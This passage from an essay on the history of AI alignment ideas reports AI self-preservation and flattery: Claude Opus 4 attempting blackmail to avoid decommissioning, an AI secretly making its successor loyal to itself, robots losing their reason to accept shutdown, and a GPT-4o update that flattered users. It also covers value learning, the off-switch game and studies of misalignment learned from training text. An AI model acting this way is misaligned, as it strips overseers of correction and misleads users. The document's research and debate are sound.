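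Critics have also asked why only living humans count, and whether a simulation detailed enough to predict people's wishes would contain people who could suffer. These are good reasons not to build the system as described, and Yudkowsky did not offer the description as instructions for building it. In 2004 he ranked the definition of Friendliness below the technical problem of keeping *any* well-specified goal intact while a machine rewrites itself.

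### Tiny smiling faces

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, made a simpler proposal in 2001. Engineers would first train machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as basic emotional values, so that human happiness would reinforce the new machines' behaviour and unhappiness would discourage it.

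Yudkowsky replied, in a chapter published in 2008, that a superintelligence built this way might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of smiling faces. The recogniser learns from examples, and a simple picture of a smile may pass its test as well as a happy person does. The picture also takes far less matter to make. If each one weighs a millionth of a gram, the matter in one 70-kilogram person is enough for 70 billion of them.

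Hibbard answered that Yudkowsky had assumed a stupid implementation. He argued that by the time people could build a superintelligence, they could also build a recogniser better than any human, and that humans can easily tell a person from a microscopic drawing.

Hibbard was probably right about the drawings, but his proposal has a more general problem. A recogniser that never confuses a drawing with a person on ordinary examples may still fail on the strange ones that a powerful optimiser searches for. In 2015 Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune searched for images that would score highly with neural networks trained to recognise objects. They found pictures that look like static or wallpaper to people, but that the networks labelled as familiar objects with over 99 per cent confidence. The networks recognised photographs well, but they had not been trained on the kinds of images that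 such a search finds.

A perfect recogniser wouldn't be enough either. If it detects only happiness, the machine can score well by drugging everybody. Hibbard's proposal therefore needs a broader account of what is good for people, but he chose to train a recogniser because such an account is hard to write down.

Companies now do something roughly similar. They train one model to predict which answers people will rate highly, then train a chatbot to score well with it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This is a mild version of Yudkowsky's problem. Approval went up in ways that did users no good, but OpenAI noticed within days and could reverse the update.

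Hibbard and Yudkowsky also disagreed about politics. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard argues that we must accept the competitive motives humans evolved with but can design the motives of machines. He calls for a broad political movement to regulate super-intelligent machines, which he feared would end the roughly equal distribution of intelligence in society. Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that regulators would probably favour unworkable theories of Friendly AI, and that it was better to support good projects.

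### Machines that learn what to value

Daniel Dewey gave the idea of an uncertain goal a mathematical form in *Learning What to Value* (2011). He began with an objection to ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries to collect as much reward as possible. If the reward arrives whenever a person presses a button, a capable machine will want the button pressed, whatever the person meant to encourage. Dewey's alternative has a list of possible utility functions and a rule for judging, from evidence, how likely each is to be the right one. Leaving aside uncertainty about what its actions will do, the machine picks the action with the highest value of

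Σ P(U | evidence) × U(outcome)

where the sum runs over all the candidate functions U. This is close to Yudkowsky's external reference, with a definite formula in place of a description.

The formula doesn't specify what counts as evidence, and a bad choice brings back the problem with the button. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want the flat cleaned or to want to be left in peace, and it can achieve a value of 5 in the first case and 10 in the second. If it waits for him to say which he wants, its expected value is (5 + 10) / 2 = 7.5. If it can talk him into saying that he wants peace, and the rule counts this as proof, its expected value is 10. To prevent this, the rule must treat the owner's wishes as something the robot can learn about but can't change by tampering with the evidence.

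*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and two colleagues, describes a game in which a human and a robot play for the same score, but only the human knows at the start what earns points. The robot must learn this from what she does. It should not adopt her wishes as its own, because a robot that sees someone wanting coffee in the morning should make her coffee, not want some itself. The human also has a reason to teach, since she may score better by demonstrating something slowly and clearly than by doing it in the way that would be best if she were alone.

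The same group then studied a version with an off switch, and a small example shows why such a robot might leave the switch alone. A household robot finds a box of old papers. It thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that they are rubbish, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 to the owner, and a 30 per cent chance that they are treasured letters, in which case it costs her 20. If it throws them out, it expects

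0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1

If the robot asks first, and she knows the answer and stops it when the papers are letters, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 = 7, so it asks. It lets her stop it without any rule about obedience, because she would do so only when stopping is better by the standard they share.

The advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the owner makes mistakes:

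| Robot's confidence that the papers are rubbish | Throws them out | Asks an owner who is never wrong | Asks an owner who is wrong one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.0 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.9 |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 9.0 |

At 99 per cent confidence, the robot should ignore an owner who errs one time in ten. That is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But a robot with a faulty list of possible goals may become just as confident of the wrong one. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that errors in the robot's beliefs about what people value can remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. Yudkowsky has made the related objection that an AI which has learned all it can from people no longer has anything to gain by deferring to them. It will then act on its final estimate even if that estimate is wrong. The formal models confirm his argument of 2001 that uncertainty gives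 a machine a reason to accept correction, but they also show how it can lose that reason.

### From "friendly" to "aligned"

By the time of these papers, researchers were using a different name. Daniel Shapiro and Ross Shachter had used "value alignment" in the title of a 2002 paper about software agents and their users, but the term spread later. In 2014 Russell wrote that the field should build intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute titled its research agenda from about the same time *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*.

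"Friendly" was always a slightly unfortunate word because it suggests a machine with a warm personality, which Yudkowsky had warned readers at length not to imagine. "Alignment" sounds more like engineering, which probably made the subject easier to discuss in computer science departments.

The new word can also describe a narrower aim. In 2018 Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed calling an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. An AI that faithfully helps a dictator would be aligned with him in this sense, but it would not be Friendly in Yudkowsky's. Researchers can work on Christiano's version without first agreeing about what is good for humanity, though it leaves open whom the machine should serve.

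AI developers now publish documents that describe how their models should behave. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 does several things that Yudkowsky had asked for in *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001. It mostly explains reasons instead of listing rules, because Anthropic hopes that good values and judgement will carry over to situations nobody foresaw. Anthropic also says it wants Claude to hold these values as its own, and expects parts of the document to turn out to be mistaken.

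The two approaches also differ greatly. Yudkowsky expected an AI that understands and rewrites its own source code, and he wanted its goals to be part of a transparent design. Anthropic uses its constitution to produce and judge training material for a neural network that people only partly understand, so the text describes the intended result but can't guarantee it. The constitution also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. Yudkowsky rejected prohibitions as the foundation of a design, though his ethical injunctions have a similar purpose.

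Yudkowsky and Anthropic disagree most sharply about why the machine should accept correction. Yudkowsky derived this from the AI's uncertainty about its goal, and warned against adding it as a separate command. Anthropic asks Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight during the present period, ahead of its broader ethical judgement, and does not want this to depend on whether Claude doubts its own values. Claude may object and refuse to take part in something it finds wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage or escape to get its way. Anthropic's reason is that training may have given the model bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing. A model like that might be entirely confident in its values and so no longer check with people before acting.

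## How the ideas passed from fiction to researchers

Yudkowsky quoted Terry Pratchett and Greg Egan in *Creating Friendly AI*, so he had certainly read both. For most pairs of story and researcher, the only evidence of influence is a resemblance. Two people may write down much the same idea about powerful machines because one read the other, both read somebody else, or the idea is a fairly natural one.

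Even a researcher who cites a story may not have got the idea from it. People also cite stories to illustrate what they already think, especially stories their audience knows.

### Researchers who named their fiction

In 1951 Turing told radio listeners to expect machines to take control, and he cited Butler's *Erewhon*. He took this outcome from Butler but explained it differently, since Turing's machines overtake humans by learning and Butler's do so through selection.

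In his 1960 article, Wiener named Butler twice and treated him as a forecaster who had been right despite poor evidence. He first complained that people who think a machine can only give back what its maker put in had "pooh-poohed" the danger and contradicted Butler's prediction. He granted that the machines of Butler's day were far less hazardous, because they supplied power but did not think or communicate. Later in the article, he wrote that the catastrophe Butler foresaw was coming nearer as machines became more capable.

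Wiener also knew W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw" well enough to mention the paw's first owner, whose last wish was for death. He had already used the tale in his 1949 essay for the *New York Times*, next to the warning about what we ask machines to do. Because the story and the idea appear together so early, it is hard to tell whether the story gave him the idea or only a good way to explain it.

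Čapek's influence on Wiener is much less clear. Wiener had almost certainly heard of *R.U.R.*, but it is not among the three tales he retold.

I. J. Good acknowledged science fiction without naming any stories. In 1965 he wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be our last invention, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. He found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". The remark shows that he had met the idea in fiction, but not that he had read any particular story, such as Campbell's "The Last Evolution".

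The longest list comes from Minsky (1984), in *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*. Besides older tales of magic, he mentions four fictional machines, each with a different motive. Williamson's humanoids protect us from ourselves, Colossus saves us from an enemy we had not suspected, HAL decides that we can't properly appreciate the mission we gave it, and the Mailman, from Vinge's own novel, simply has ambitions. Minsky attributes *Colossus* to "D.H.Jones" instead of D. F. Jones, so he was perhaps writing from memory. The stories may have shaped his worry, but he had worked on AI for about thirty years by then and may have picked them to suit readers who had just finished a science fiction novel.

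### Traffic in both directions

Researchers had also helped to make some of this fiction. Minsky advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001*, and film histories usually credit Good as a consultant too. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, Minsky and Good show in the 1980s how to grow neural networks automatically. So when Minsky cited HAL in 1984, he was citing a machine he had helped to make plausible. Minsky reportedly also advised James P. Hogan on *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*.

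Vernor Vinge was both a researcher and a novelist. His 1993 essay on the singularity suggested that science fiction writers had felt the problem first, because they could not write convincingly about a future run by minds greater than their own. Yudkowsky says that reading Vinge as a teenager set the direction of his work. His account is good evidence of where his interest came from, but weaker evidence of where he got his later arguments about the design of goals, since those are not in Vinge's essay.

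Fiction readers and technical writers met on mailing lists. The Extropians list grew up in the 1990s around a group of technological optimists who discussed life extension, nanotechnology, digital money and AI. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson all posted to it. Yudkowsky later started his own list, SL4, named after "shock level 4" on his scale of how much future technology a person can contemplate calmly. He put the average science fiction fan at level 2, the Extropians at level 3, and people at ease with an intelligence explosion at level 4. He evidently thought fiction prepared people for the subject, but not nearly enough.

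The October 2000 exchange about the self-improving buggy was typical of this mixture. Damien Broderick wrote science fiction, Ben Goertzel was trying to build an AI, and Yudkowsky was working out what such an AI should want. On a list like that, one person can retell a plot from memory, and another can use it months later as a hypothetical case without knowing where it came from. A missing citation is therefore poor evidence that a list member thought of an idea independently, and the surviving archives also have gaps.

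| Source | Reader | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, *Erewhon* | Turing, 1951 | Names it in a talk | Certain for the outcome, not for his reasons |
| Butler | Wiener, 1960 | Names him twice | Certain |
| Jacobs, "The Monkey's Paw" | Wiener, from 1949 | Retells the plot | Certain, but perhaps only an illustration |
| Čapek, *R.U.R.* | Wiener | Not among his three tales | Weak |
| Science fiction in general | Good, 1965 | His own remark | Certain for the genre, not for any story |
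| Williamson, Jones, Clarke, Vinge | Minsky, 1984 | Names a machine from each | Certain, but perhaps only illustrations |
| Good and Minsky | Clarke, 1968 | The novel names both | Certain, from research to fiction |
| Minsky | Hogan, 1979 | Later reports | Probable |
| Vinge | Yudkowsky, 1990s | His own account | Strong for his interest, weak for his arguments |
| Pratchett, Egan | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Quotes both | Certain, as illustrations |
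| Dick, "Autofac" | Yudkowsky | A reader's comparison | Resemblance only |
| Lem's discs | Bostrom, Yudkowsky | Similar plots | Resemblance only |

### Resemblances without a known link

The most striking fictional resemblance to the paperclip maximiser is Stanisław Lem's Machine, which turns citizens into shining discs. An English translation appeared in 1982, so Bostrom or Yudkowsky could have read it before anyone wrote about paperclips, but there is no known evidence that either did. Someone who imagines a powerful machine with a pointless goal will arrive at a planet covered in pointless objects without having read Lem.

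Federico's *The school of science fiction*, a blog essay that a reader reposted on LessWrong, claims that several of Philip K. Dick's stories anticipate Yudkowsky's idea of unfriendly AI. It compares "Autofac" with Yudkowsky's remark that an AI can have a use for your atoms without loving or hating you. The comparison is good, but Federico offers no evidence that Yudkowsky had the story in mind.

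Dates can sometimes rule out a link. Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" was published seven years before Wiener's article, but Wiener had written its central sentence before Sheckley wrote the story. Good used the same learning principle as Alfred Marshall, whose paper was still unpublished at the time. So at least some of these ideas occurred to more than one person independently.

### Is the worry only borrowed fiction?

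One criticism of researchers who warn about AI is that they may simply be retelling the stories they grew up on, in which machines take over. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a version of this charge in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He calls the fear of computers that enslave us "the original sci-fi dystopia" and treats the fear of a badly chosen goal as its newer version. He traces Wiener's warnings back to the Romantics, and perhaps to Prometheus, Pandora and Faust. The editor's introduction to the essay goes further by listing Pandora, Frankenstein and HAL alongside the Y2K bug. But the Y2K bug was a real fault in computer programs, so being on that list is little evidence of whether something was worth worrying about.

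An argument can be sound whatever inspired it. The physicist Leo Szilard read about atomic bombs in an H. G. Wells novel in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next year. Wells also wrote about a metal that blocks gravity, but that idea led to no discovery. Physicists had to check each idea separately, and arguments about AI need to be checked the same way.

Pinker does argue about the merits, and most of his arguments don't depend on robot stories. He objects that those who warn of dangerous AI confuse intelligence with motivation, since "Being smart is not the same as wanting something". Like Yudkowsky, he traces the human urge to dominate to evolution, which is a good argument against stories in which machines revolt. But his distinction between intelligence and motivation is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a premise of the argument about badly chosen goals.

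Pinker calls the accidental version self-refuting. He says it assumes that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI clever enough to rewire brains would be too stupid to understand a request. He also says that interpreting what a speaker intends is part of intelligence. That may be true, but by his own first argument, a machine could understand the intention perfectly without having the goal of carrying it out.

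He also points out that a mind can't learn about the world just by thinking faster, because it has to test its explanations and wait for events to happen. This is a good reason to doubt the fastest versions of the intelligence explosion, though a slower machine could still have a bad goal. He also relies on how narrow AI systems were in 2019, which is less reassuring now that AI systems write most of the code at the company that makes them.

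Pinker's best argument is about institutions. Death rates in industry, homes and transport have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks, because people studied accidents and changed designs and rules. He expects engineers to treat AI in the same way. But people can learn from accidents only if they survive them and can still change the design afterwards. Wiener chose nuclear war as his main example because it gives people no chance to learn this way. People disagree about whether advanced AI will be more like factories or more like nuclear war.

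In a 2007 essay on what he called generalisation from fictional evidence, Yudkowsky also complained that people open discussions of AI with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though the films were historical cases. They know the events are fictional, but they still argue about how far reality will differ from the film instead of starting from what they know.

A storyteller has to choose details that a forecaster could leave open. Suppose a story about the future contains ten independent details, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all ten are right is about 11 per cent. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, even though vivid details make it more convincing.

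Storytellers also leave out events that would make a poor plot. Yudkowsky cites Bostrom's observation that films hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly, with no warning and nobody to take its place. Readers of fiction may therefore expect too much conflict and overestimate the chance of winning it. Someone who has learned from films that dangerous machines are hostile may be less wary of a machine that is polite and useful.

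The same warning applies to Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump and Bostrom's paperclips, which are also invented. They are safer to reason with because their assumptions are explicit, so a reader can change one and see whether the disaster still follows. But they can show only that a goal could lead to disaster, not how likely that is. Wiener was careful about this. After retelling his tales, he claimed that we should expect disaster wherever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" are coupled in a common task. A critic has to answer that claim even if they dismiss the story of the monkey's paw.

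Early reading may still affect who finds the argument convincing. Federico had failed to persuade his friends that friendly AI matters, and one of his two explanations was that they had not read enough science fiction when young. This is only a guess, but if he is right, agreement among people who grew up with the same books is weaker evidence for the argument than it looks, and the indifference of people who never read them is not strong evidence against it.

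### Language models that learn from the stories

Since about 2020, stories about AI have also mattered because AI systems learn from them. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word in text that includes novels, film summaries and essays about AI risk. Developers then train it to behave as a helpful assistant. In March 2025 Alexander Turner, who had earlier worked on the power-seeking theorems, warned that text about misbehaving AI might teach a model to expect AIs to misbehave, and so to misbehave itself. This is usually called self-fulfilling misalignment.

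Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) describe *Alignment Pretraining* as the first controlled study of the idea. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. The models differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers used a list of terms to filter out most discussion of AI, including villains such as HAL. The filter affected about 9 per cent of the data. Two more were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AIs behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

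The researchers then gave each model thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. They had based the artificial documents on some of these questions and kept the rest back as a check. Before any assistant training, the models chose the bad action this often:

| What the model read | Questions with matching documents | Questions kept back |
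|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so 45 and 51 per cent may partly reflect confusion rather than a bad disposition. The extra documents about misbehaving AIs also made no difference on the held-out questions. The results for the filtered text and for the documents about well-behaved AIs are much clearer, since both are well below 50 per cent.

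The good examples still had an effect after assistant training. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on extra documents about misbehaving AIs now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has already been given many examples of it.

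None of this isolates the effect of fiction. The filter removed news and research along with novels, and the artificial documents included papers and lectures as well as science fiction. When the researchers tried stories alone, among them *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten with a loyal AI companion, the results were much worse than with documents about the situations in the test. Perhaps stories spend too many words on scenery and plot, or models this small can't apply an example of kindness in a story to a question about shutdown. The models were far less capable than the leading ones, the questions were simple, and the cost of pretraining ruled out repeating each run.

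OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a more capable model, about the size of its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about misbehaving ones, and a third on neither. All three then had extensive training in reasoning, but no safety training. On the original questions the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the gaps were small. In more realistic conversations the good and bad documents usually had similar effects, and in tasks where the model acts on its own, the three copies did about equally well on average. OpenAI calls these early results and says it may have used too few documents.

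Anthropic has made the most direct claim about science fiction. In one of its tests, a model handling email learns that it is about to be decommissioned and that the man in charge is having an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 tried blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs, and that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so in this test. The longer account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), argues that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. On this account, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would, having "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction.

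Kutasov and colleagues have some evidence for this. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if it were playing a different character. They also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution together with new stories about admirable AIs, none of them about blackmail, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. In further experiments, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through later training. So stories can change how a model behaves. But the researchers never removed science fiction from the training data, and the new training could have worked even if science fiction hadn't caused the blackmail. A small set of conversations in which Claude advised people on ethical dilemmas also worked very well, and it contained no stories about AI.

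Anthropic and OpenAI used different documents, models and later training, which may explain much of the disagreement. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) shows how much later training can matter, using models with up to 110 billion parameters. The training documents described a made-up shipping trade, not misbehaving AI, in which dispatchers follow a charter even when another choice would be more profitable. After training on 190 million tokens of these documents, and on examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship, the largest model followed the charter in 90 per cent of cases where the two conflicted. When 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13 per cent. The model could still recite the charter, and its stated preference was for following rules over making money.

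Removing every story about a wicked AI from the training data might not stop a model from learning to behave badly, because models can also pick up habits from human characters. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person advises another. In 100 of them, the adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations where the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. A model trained only on harmless stories did so in 0.9 per cent of the conversations with insults.

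The model also copied some characters more than others. In another experiment, helpful characters began to talk about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The trained assistant was more likely to talk about bees, which *Story Imprinting* attributes to its resemblance to the helpful characters. Ordinary fiction may have a much weaker effect, because these models were given thousands of similar stories at the end of their training, whereas a novel is one document among billions. But if the same preference applies to ordinary fiction, the Terminator may influence a chatbot less than Williamson's humanoids, who are excellent assistants but don't let people drive cars.

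## Why it is hard to say who was first

Alfred Marshall described a learning machine around 1867, but hardly anyone could read about it until 1994, so he was early but not influential. People still disagree about who thought of the paperclip maximiser, an example from 2003 whose two possible inventors knew each other's work, even though priority claims (claims about who stated an idea first) should be easier to settle than claims about influence.

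### What "first" leaves open

Luke Muehlhauser compiled the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* in 2012, when he ran the Singularity Institute. A comment beneath it suggests that John von Neumann may have been the first to talk explicitly about machines that create machines more intelligent than themselves. Checking this claim raises several questions, even though it sounds precise.

- Which idea exactly? In the passages people usually quote, von Neumann spoke of more complex automata, not cleverer ones.
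- At which of the four levels? Campbell's "The Last Evolution" had a series of ever more capable machines in 1932. Von Neumann can be first only if a mechanism in a story isn't enough.
- In which dated text? Von Neumann gave the lecture in 1948, and it appeared in print in 1951.
- Public to whom? An audience of scientists heard the lecture, but anyone with the price of a pulp magazine could have read Campbell.
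- Independent of whom? Nobody has shown that von Neumann read Campbell, or that he hadn't.

Depending on the answers, von Neumann was either first or sixteen years late.

### Who thought of the paperclips?

On 11 March 2003 Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians mailing list that he expected hostile AIs to have none of the qualities under discussion, only "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". He did not explain the paperclips or present them as a new idea. In the same thread he gave a more technical example, AIXI-tl, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an agent that maximises reward with limited computing time.

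Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that ran from 28 July to 2 August 2003, at least 139 days after Yudkowsky's post. An archived copy of Bostrom's homepage from 29 July does not include the paper, but one from 5 August does. On present evidence, Yudkowsky was the first to put paperclips into a public text that still exists.

But academics submit papers well before a conference, and we don't know when Bostrom wrote this one. He could have written the paperclip passages in late 2002 or in May 2003. If he had drafted them by January 2003, he was the first to write the example down, although he was the second to publish it.

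The casual wording of the March post is consistent with several explanations. Yudkowsky may have been using a favourite example of his own, alluding to something Bostrom had told him, or repeating a joke that neither of them invented.

Yudkowsky has cautiously claimed credit for the example. "As far as I know, it's me," he said on Sam Harris's podcast in February 2018, adding that people had searched the archives of the mailing list. In February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find an earlier message in which he remembered describing an AI whose makers lose control of its utility function, and the easiest way to satisfy the resulting function is to make tiny molecules shaped like paperclips. Nobody seems to have found it. The offer suggests that his memory is sincere, but he was trying to recall something at least twenty years old.

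Most of these dates come from a forum comment whose poster had asked the AI model Claude to do the research, and the mailing list archives show that the comment contains at least one mistake. It says that paperclips were first discussed on SL4, Yudkowsky's own list, in June 2004. But Yudkowsky discussed a mind that only wants paperclips there on 15 February 2004, and his message reproduces an earlier one of his about "transforming everything in sight into paperclips". The comment also reports no mention of paperclips on either list before March 2003, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because the search missed two messages in 2004 and could have missed others.

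The comment calls the record consistent with independent invention, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky drew different lessons from the example. Independent invention is possible, but it doesn't seem likely. A writer who needs a worthless aim for a machine could choose buttons, teaspoons or garden gnomes. Suppose that we start with even odds on whether the two men's examples are connected, and that a connected example would always have the same object. If an independent writer would choose paperclips one time in 50, the match raises the chance of a connection to

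1 / (1 + 1/50) = 98 per cent

Paperclips may have been a more obvious choice than that, since Microsoft added an animated one to its Office software in 1997. If one writer in four would have picked them without a connection, the chance of a connection is still 80 per cent.

The calculation doesn't show the direction of any borrowing. Bostrom cites two works by Yudkowsky in the paper, so he had certainly been reading him, but he credits nobody for the paperclips. This is slight evidence that he didn't take them from Yudkowsky's writing, though people rarely cite a conversation. The two men were in touch that year, and Bostrom was a guest on SL4's chat channel in September.

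The lack of a mention is just as hard to interpret in Yudkowsky's case. In October 2003, Yudkowsky (2003) posted *HUMOR* to SL4, with a table of 28 comic outcomes for a Friendly AI project that goes wrong, for use with dice. In one, the AI takes any spoken request literally and grants it as a wish. None involves paperclips, which is a little surprising if he already thought of them as his standard example. However, unlike a paperclip maximiser, most of the AIs in the jokes have absorbed some human value, which they apply oddly.

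LessWrong editors have changed the credit for the paperclip maximizer at least twice. An old version of the LessWrong wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* page reads "First described by Bostrom (2003)". In the edit history of the present wiki, editors replaced this with a reference to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom "circa 2003", and then with Yudkowsky's mention of the idea on the Extropians list. The account based on conversations may well be true, but it is the only one of the three that nobody can check.

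### A bad order or a goal that nobody chose

The dispute is also about what the example means. In December 2018 Yudkowsky wrote that he had originally meant a complete failure of alignment, which leaves a superintelligence with a goal that looks "randomly-rolled" to us. Researchers call this an inner alignment failure, as opposed to an outer one, in which the makers choose a bad goal.

The dated texts give the machine's aim several different origins:

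| Date | Text | Where the machine's aim comes from |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Yudkowsky, Extropians list | He doesn't explain |
| May 2003 | Yudkowsky, SL4 (mannequins, no paperclips) | Experts train it |
| August 2003 | Bostrom's paper | Programmers make a big mistake in designing the goal system |
| February 2004 | Yudkowsky, SL4 | Somebody builds it |
| December 2018 | Yudkowsky, on Twitter | The attempt to align the machine fails |

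In the exchange of February 2004, another member, Keith Henson, suggested that a paperclip machine might start to wonder what paperclips are for, then switch to report covers, which hold paper together better, and finally to magnetic storage. Yudkowsky asked why any of that would matter to a mind that only wants paperclips. He added that people who want something else "should not build a paperclip optimization process, of course". The remark is about a goal that a person gives the machine, as in the reading he later rejected. But it was an aside in a discussion of whether distant copies of an AI could stay in agreement.

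The message of May 2003 comes closest to what Yudkowsky remembers. Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognise human happiness, and Yudkowsky objected that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the training just as well. He was describing a tiny, easily made object that happens to satisfy a machine's goal, two months before Bostrom's talk. He did not publish a similar objection, with smiling faces, until 2008. He may since have merged this message with the one about paperclips, although that is a guess. The words survive in Hibbard's reply, which quotes them to disagree with them.

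The mannequins are also hard to classify. The failure is an outer one if the machine learned exactly what the experts taught and they should have taught something else, and an inner one if it learned a cruder pattern than the one they had in mind. It isn't clear from the message which of these happened, and Yudkowsky had little reason to separate them in 2003. "Inner alignment" became a standard term only in 2019, so anyone who uses it to describe what he meant in 2003 is putting his ideas into later vocabulary.

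Part of the idea appeared even earlier, in a 2002 message by Yudkowsky. He feared that an AI's goals would by default be "automatically, eternally, and absolutely stable", even when people would find them "boring and stupid and wrong". He described a fixed and worthless goal but did not tie it to a particular object.

He has also used the example in other ways. In the list of statements that Caplan answered in 2016, the paperclip maximiser illustrates instrumental goals. *Paperclip maximizer*, a reference article Yudkowsky wrote with others, defines the machine's utility as the number of paperclips multiplied by how many seconds each one lasts. These are literal paperclips, and the definition applies however the machine came to have this goal.

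The LessWrong editors first stated as fact that the original lesson was about inner failure, then changed the text to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this. The later wording is better, since his statement came fifteen years after the March post. Some readers also disliked the new name, "squiggle maximizer", because it pushed aside the version most people had learned. Their objection is fair, because even if Yudkowsky is right about what he meant, a machine with a badly chosen goal is still worth thinking about, and Bostrom's paper is the earliest known text that uses paperclips to explain it.

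### Did George Eliot copy Butler?

Butler thought Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. His novel came out in 1872 and her dialogue in 1879, and both are about machines that reproduce and evolve while people decline. Taylor and Dorin, who compared the two, think the truth is more complicated.

Both writers had read about Darwin's theory and lived in a country full of factories where machines helped to make other machines. When someone in Eliot's dialogue asks the narrator where his ideas come from, he replies that they seem to be "flying around in the air with other germs". This could be a sly admission that Eliot borrowed the idea, but it also fairly describes the 1870s, when such ideas were in circulation.

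The reasoning about paperclips gives a weaker result here because the shared theme is less arbitrary. If two in three writers who thought about evolving machines would have imagined them reproducing and displacing people, the match raises the probability of borrowing from 50 per cent to only 1 / (1 + 2/3), or 60 per cent. Butler would have had a better case if Eliot had repeated something peculiar to him, such as his comparison of machine builders to bees pollinating flowers. Mapmakers sometimes add an invented street to detect copying, because a rival who did his own survey would not include it.

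### The famous text and the first text

People who cite Good on the intelligence explosion nearly always cite his 1965 paper. He had already described the process in 1959, in "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata", and Muehlhauser also lists a 1962 article. A reader of the timeline then found a passage from 1951 that "hints toward" the idea. Searching has moved the date back fourteen years so far, and earlier sources may still turn up.

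The 1965 paper still deserves most of its citations. In it, Good named the intelligence explosion and gave the definition of an ultraintelligent machine that critics needed to find the gaps in his argument. A historian looking for his earliest thoughts should instead cite his work from 1951 or 1959.

The story of an AI that consumes the solar system to prove the Riemann hypothesis is attributed to Marvin Minsky, but there is no known original text. In their standard textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write that Minsky "once suggested" it, but they don't give a date. In his 1984 warning about machines that put their goals ahead of ours, Minsky mentions a genie and four fictional machines, but not the Riemann hypothesis.

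An Extropians message of 30 April 2001 shows that the example existed by then. John Marlow had joked about a computer called HAL that promises to end an AIDS epidemic and bring peace to the Middle East, then announces its solution, "ELIMINATE CARBON-BASED BIPEDS". Yudkowsky replied that this was "a subgoal stomping on a supergoal", meaning that a step towards the real aim had destroyed it. He referred readers to the entry "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe" in his institute's glossary, without mentioning Minsky.

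The message proves only that an entry with this title existed, not what it said. But if the entry told the story people tell now, Yudkowsky was already using an example in which a machine ruins everything for a harmless-looking aim nearly two years before the paperclip example. The paperclip example made the aim worthless as well. That was useful, but it was a much smaller invention than "the idea that an AI could destroy the world by accident", which people sometimes say the dispute is about.

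### Records that change or disappear

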